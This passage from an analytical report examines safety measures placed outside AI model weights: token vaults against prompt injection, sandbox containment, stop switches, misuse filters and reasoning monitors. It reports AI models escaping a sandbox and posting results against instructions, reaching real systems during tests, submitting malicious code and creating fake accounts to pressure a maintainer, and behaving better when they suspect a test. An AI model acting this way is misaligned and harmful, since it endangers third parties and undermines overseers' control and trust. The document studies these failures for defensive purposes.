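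| Human approval | A person noticing a bad request | More requests, and harder ones to judge | How many planted bad requests people catch |

The same measure can belong in different rows depending on how a developer builds it. For example, a developer can add a line to the prompt about confirming deletions, which leaves the timing of the requests up to the model, or have the harness hold every delete command until the user approves it by clicking a button.

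### Access tokens in Managed Agents

In Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies, Anthropic replaced a safety measure that relied on the model's limits with one that mostly doesn't. The measure concerned access tokens, the strings of characters that programs present to a service in place of a password.

In the original design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the tokens. This made the service vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. A successful injection could expose the tokens, which the attacker could then use to start unrestricted sessions.

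One remedy is narrow scoping, or issuing tokens that permit only a few operations. Anthropic objects that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, an assumption that may stop being true as Claude gets smarter. Permissions that look harmless individually may allow something harmful when a capable model combines them.

Anthropic put the access tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them. For code repositories, the service uses the token during setup to copy the repository into the sandbox and connect the copy to the original. The agent can then fetch and send changes without handling the token. For other tools, the tokens stay in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a separate proxy program looks up the token for that session and contacts the outside service for Claude.

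The harness never has these tokens either, so a mistake in a new version of it can't leak them. That matters for a company that rewrites its harness for each new model or lets the model rewrite it.

The design prevents theft of a token but not misuse of the access the token gives. An agent can still send bad changes to a repository it is allowed to change, so narrow scoping remains worthwhile. Scoping is partly enforced from outside the model, since the repository's server will refuse changes to any other project however clever the model is. But the assumption that the permitted changes can't do much damage becomes weaker as models improve.

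Anthropic sells the service, and its post reports no attempts to break the design. The reasoning is still convincing, because even a better model can't use a token without breaking the barrier around it.

### Containment that OpenAI's models test

Some of OpenAI's sandboxes had relied partly on models giving up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a newer model, trained for very long tasks, often kept trying. In one test, it found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour. It then published its results on a public site, following the benchmark's rules, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

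Until then, nobody could have told from the earlier models' behaviour whether the sandbox was strong or merely untested. OpenAI's checks on individual actions had a related problem, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome the user would have refused. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity.

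Software barriers such as sandboxes are likely to need more frequent testing as models get better at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra meets the company's critical cyber threshold, which covers breaking into many well-protected systems.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains the differences. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend, to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of barriers. Once employees use a model for real work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more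 on alignment, filters and monitoring.

OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through the research barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found weaknesses in more than one layer.

Such tests need repeating when the model improves, because the chance that all the barriers fail together can rise much faster than the chance that each one fails. If three barriers each have a 10% chance of failing against a model that tries to get past them, and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If a better model raises each chance to 30%, all three fail 2.7% of the time, or 27 times as often. The failures are probably not independent, since a model that can defeat one software barrier is more likely to defeat the next.

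As with tests for dangerous capabilities, failing to find a way out does not show that none exists. The model in training may be stronger than the models that tested its barriers.

OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop mechanism is built into the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. It shortens only the delay after someone gives the order. When a research model gained limited internet access in September, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours.

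A limit set outside the model can fail even if the model isn't capable of defeating it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had left them connected. One case dated from January, but Anthropic identified it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. Testing these limits only when the model is upgraded would not be enough, because a change in settings can remove a limit at any time.

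### Filters and monitors

A misuse filter is a separate program, often another model, that blocks dangerous requests or answers. It is outside the main model's weights, but unlike a missing network cable, it works only as long as it can recognise what it has to stop. Its mistakes also have worse consequences as the main model becomes more capable, so the same error rate becomes less acceptable with each upgrade.

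In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. The pause makes public access to a new model's capabilities depend on a safety measure outside its weights.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness, because they depend on the reasoning being informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in its testing that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

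### AISI's replay of a real incident

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, when it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

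In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools. They took a summary of the run from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They also asked the model what it thought of the attack.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the task, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary forbidding the attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

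The prohibition greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. With only 25 runs, the true violation rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A prohibition might also work better in the system prompt or the user's request, where such rules normally appear, than in a summary.

In the replay, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, so a model's answers to questions are not a reliable guide to how it will act. The mismatch depends partly on the wording of the question. It was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real.

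Newer Claude models attacked less, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. But they also reasoned more often that somebody might be testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test caused the improvement.

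This makes it hard to decide whether a written prohibition has become unnecessary. Suppose a developer runs Opus 5.5 in this simulation with and without the prohibition, and sees no attacks either way. The prohibition's measured benefit is then zero, which the usual calculation counts as a 100% drop since Mythos 5. But if the model didn't attack because it recognised a test, the prohibition might still matter in real use. Coding benchmarks have less of this problem, because recognising a test doesn't by itself enable a model to write a working program.

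AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

### Safety scores in four configurations

The harness can also change a model's behaviour even when it contains no barrier. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four sets of questions, either directly or in one of three harnesses. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), and whether models refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112.

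The average safety score was 75.9% with no harness and 75.1% in a ReAct loop. It was 75.0% in a harness with a critic, which is a second call to the same model that reviews the draft for unsafe, biased or false content. The only large drop, to 68.6%, was in a map-reduce harness, which splits each question into parts for separate workers and then combines their answers.

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the workers in the map-reduce harness usually didn't receive the answer options, which suggests that the lower score comes partly from a flaw in the test. Gringras therefore compared matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Changing the format moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. On sycophancy, for example, 33.7% of answers were acceptable in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. Part of this difference comes from scoring, because a program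 extracted the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones.

A harness made almost no difference when the format was held constant. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100 both with and without one. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. Starace also describes the harness effects as small once the format is constant. However, this harness gave every worker the whole question, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the map-reduce harness, whose workers saw only fragments.

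The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows changes in percentage points from each model's score with no harness.

| Model | No harness | With critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
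| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The critic is the only component here that exists for safety. It helped the lowest-scoring model most, as expected of a measure that compensates for a weakness, but the other models show no clear trend. Averaged over the models, it raised truthfulness by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1, but slightly lowered the overall score. A developer who kept the critic for a new model because it had helped Llama 4 might make the new model slightly worse.

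These results provide little evidence about agents that delete files or spend money. The ReAct harness had only a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and about a quarter of its runs used any tool. The study also did not follow one model line through several releases. Its most useful finding for agents may be that the map-reduce harness lost information. If a main agent delegates part of a task and leaves out the user's restrictions, the subagent can't follow them, however well its developer has trained it.

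### Does training absorb safety too?

When a model trains on coding tasks, it earns a reward for passing tests. It earns nothing for stopping to ask for permission, and can lose its reward if nobody is there to answer. A new model could therefore match the old harness's task score and still need all of that harness's safety measures.

OpenAI's persistent model fits this argument because the trait that made it better at long tasks also led it to test its sandbox. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also fits, since it found that the newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI turned off the model's cyber filters for those tests, so they measured what the model would attempt rather than what a customer's version could do.

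However, developers can train for safety directly. OpenAI noticed that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them, and that model stayed within its instructions for longer. This is absorption in the ordinary sense, because a harness could have dealt with the same weakness by repeating the instructions. The newer Claude models' behaviour in AISI's replay may be another example, unless it's explained by their awareness of the test.

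Training can absorb a safety measure, but only if it targets the relevant behaviour. A rise in task scores is no evidence that the model has absorbed the measure. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models suggests that absorption varies between developers.

### Removing a part can remove a check

Developers mostly remove harness parts to save time, money or code, but some of those parts also prevent accidents. When Rajasekaran dropped the sprints from Anthropic's coding harness, the evaluator no longer checked the work after each feature. Vercel replaced 18 specialised tools, each limited to what its programmer wrote, with one command line that can do anything the agent's account permits. If an old tool could only read data, removing it also removed that limit, unless the account had the same restriction.

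After such changes, developers usually publish success rates, speed and cost, which are unlikely to reveal rare accidents. If an agent deletes something important in one task out of 1,000, a benchmark of 500 tasks has about a 60% chance of containing no such accident. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without an accident.

Removal can be defended because many of the deleted parts never prevented harm, and extra checks have drawbacks. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them and approve a dangerous one too. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new monitoring cautious, and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

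Human approval also becomes impractical as people run more agents. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each agent asked for one approval an hour and every decision took a minute, the requests would keep 167 people fully occupied. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on an automatic reviewer, which refers only potentially dangerous operations to the user. This keeps the number of requests manageable, but approval then depends on the reviewer's ability to recognise danger, so it is no longer purely an outside limit.

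The better answer to the objection is to move a check out of the harness before deleting the part that contains it. A database can block deletions from the agent's account, and a stop switch can work below the harness, as OpenAI's does. The developer can then simplify the harness without weakening those protections. This doesn't work for every check. A database permission can't replace an evaluator that has to understand the task to detect a misleading report to a customer.

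### Weights without the harness

Safety measures in a harness aren't part of the model's weights, so anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, can run them without confirmation steps, filters or a sandbox. Customers can usually connect a hosted model to a different harness too. The models in AISI's tests ran without filters that Anthropic ships with generally released models such as Claude Fable 5, and the tests show how much can depend on such measures.

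Developers still have reasons not to put all their effort into training safe behaviour into the weights. Trained behaviour isn't permanent either, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. It is also slower to correct. A company can tighten a permission the day it discovers a problem, while changing the weights takes new training and new tests.

The objection is also weaker for hosted models, because the developer's filters run on its own servers and apply whichever harness the customer uses. Limits can also be built into the system they protect. A bank's rule that two people must approve a large transfer works against any agent, even one built on stolen weights with every safeguard removed. The bank does need to make sure that a model can't pass for one of the two people.
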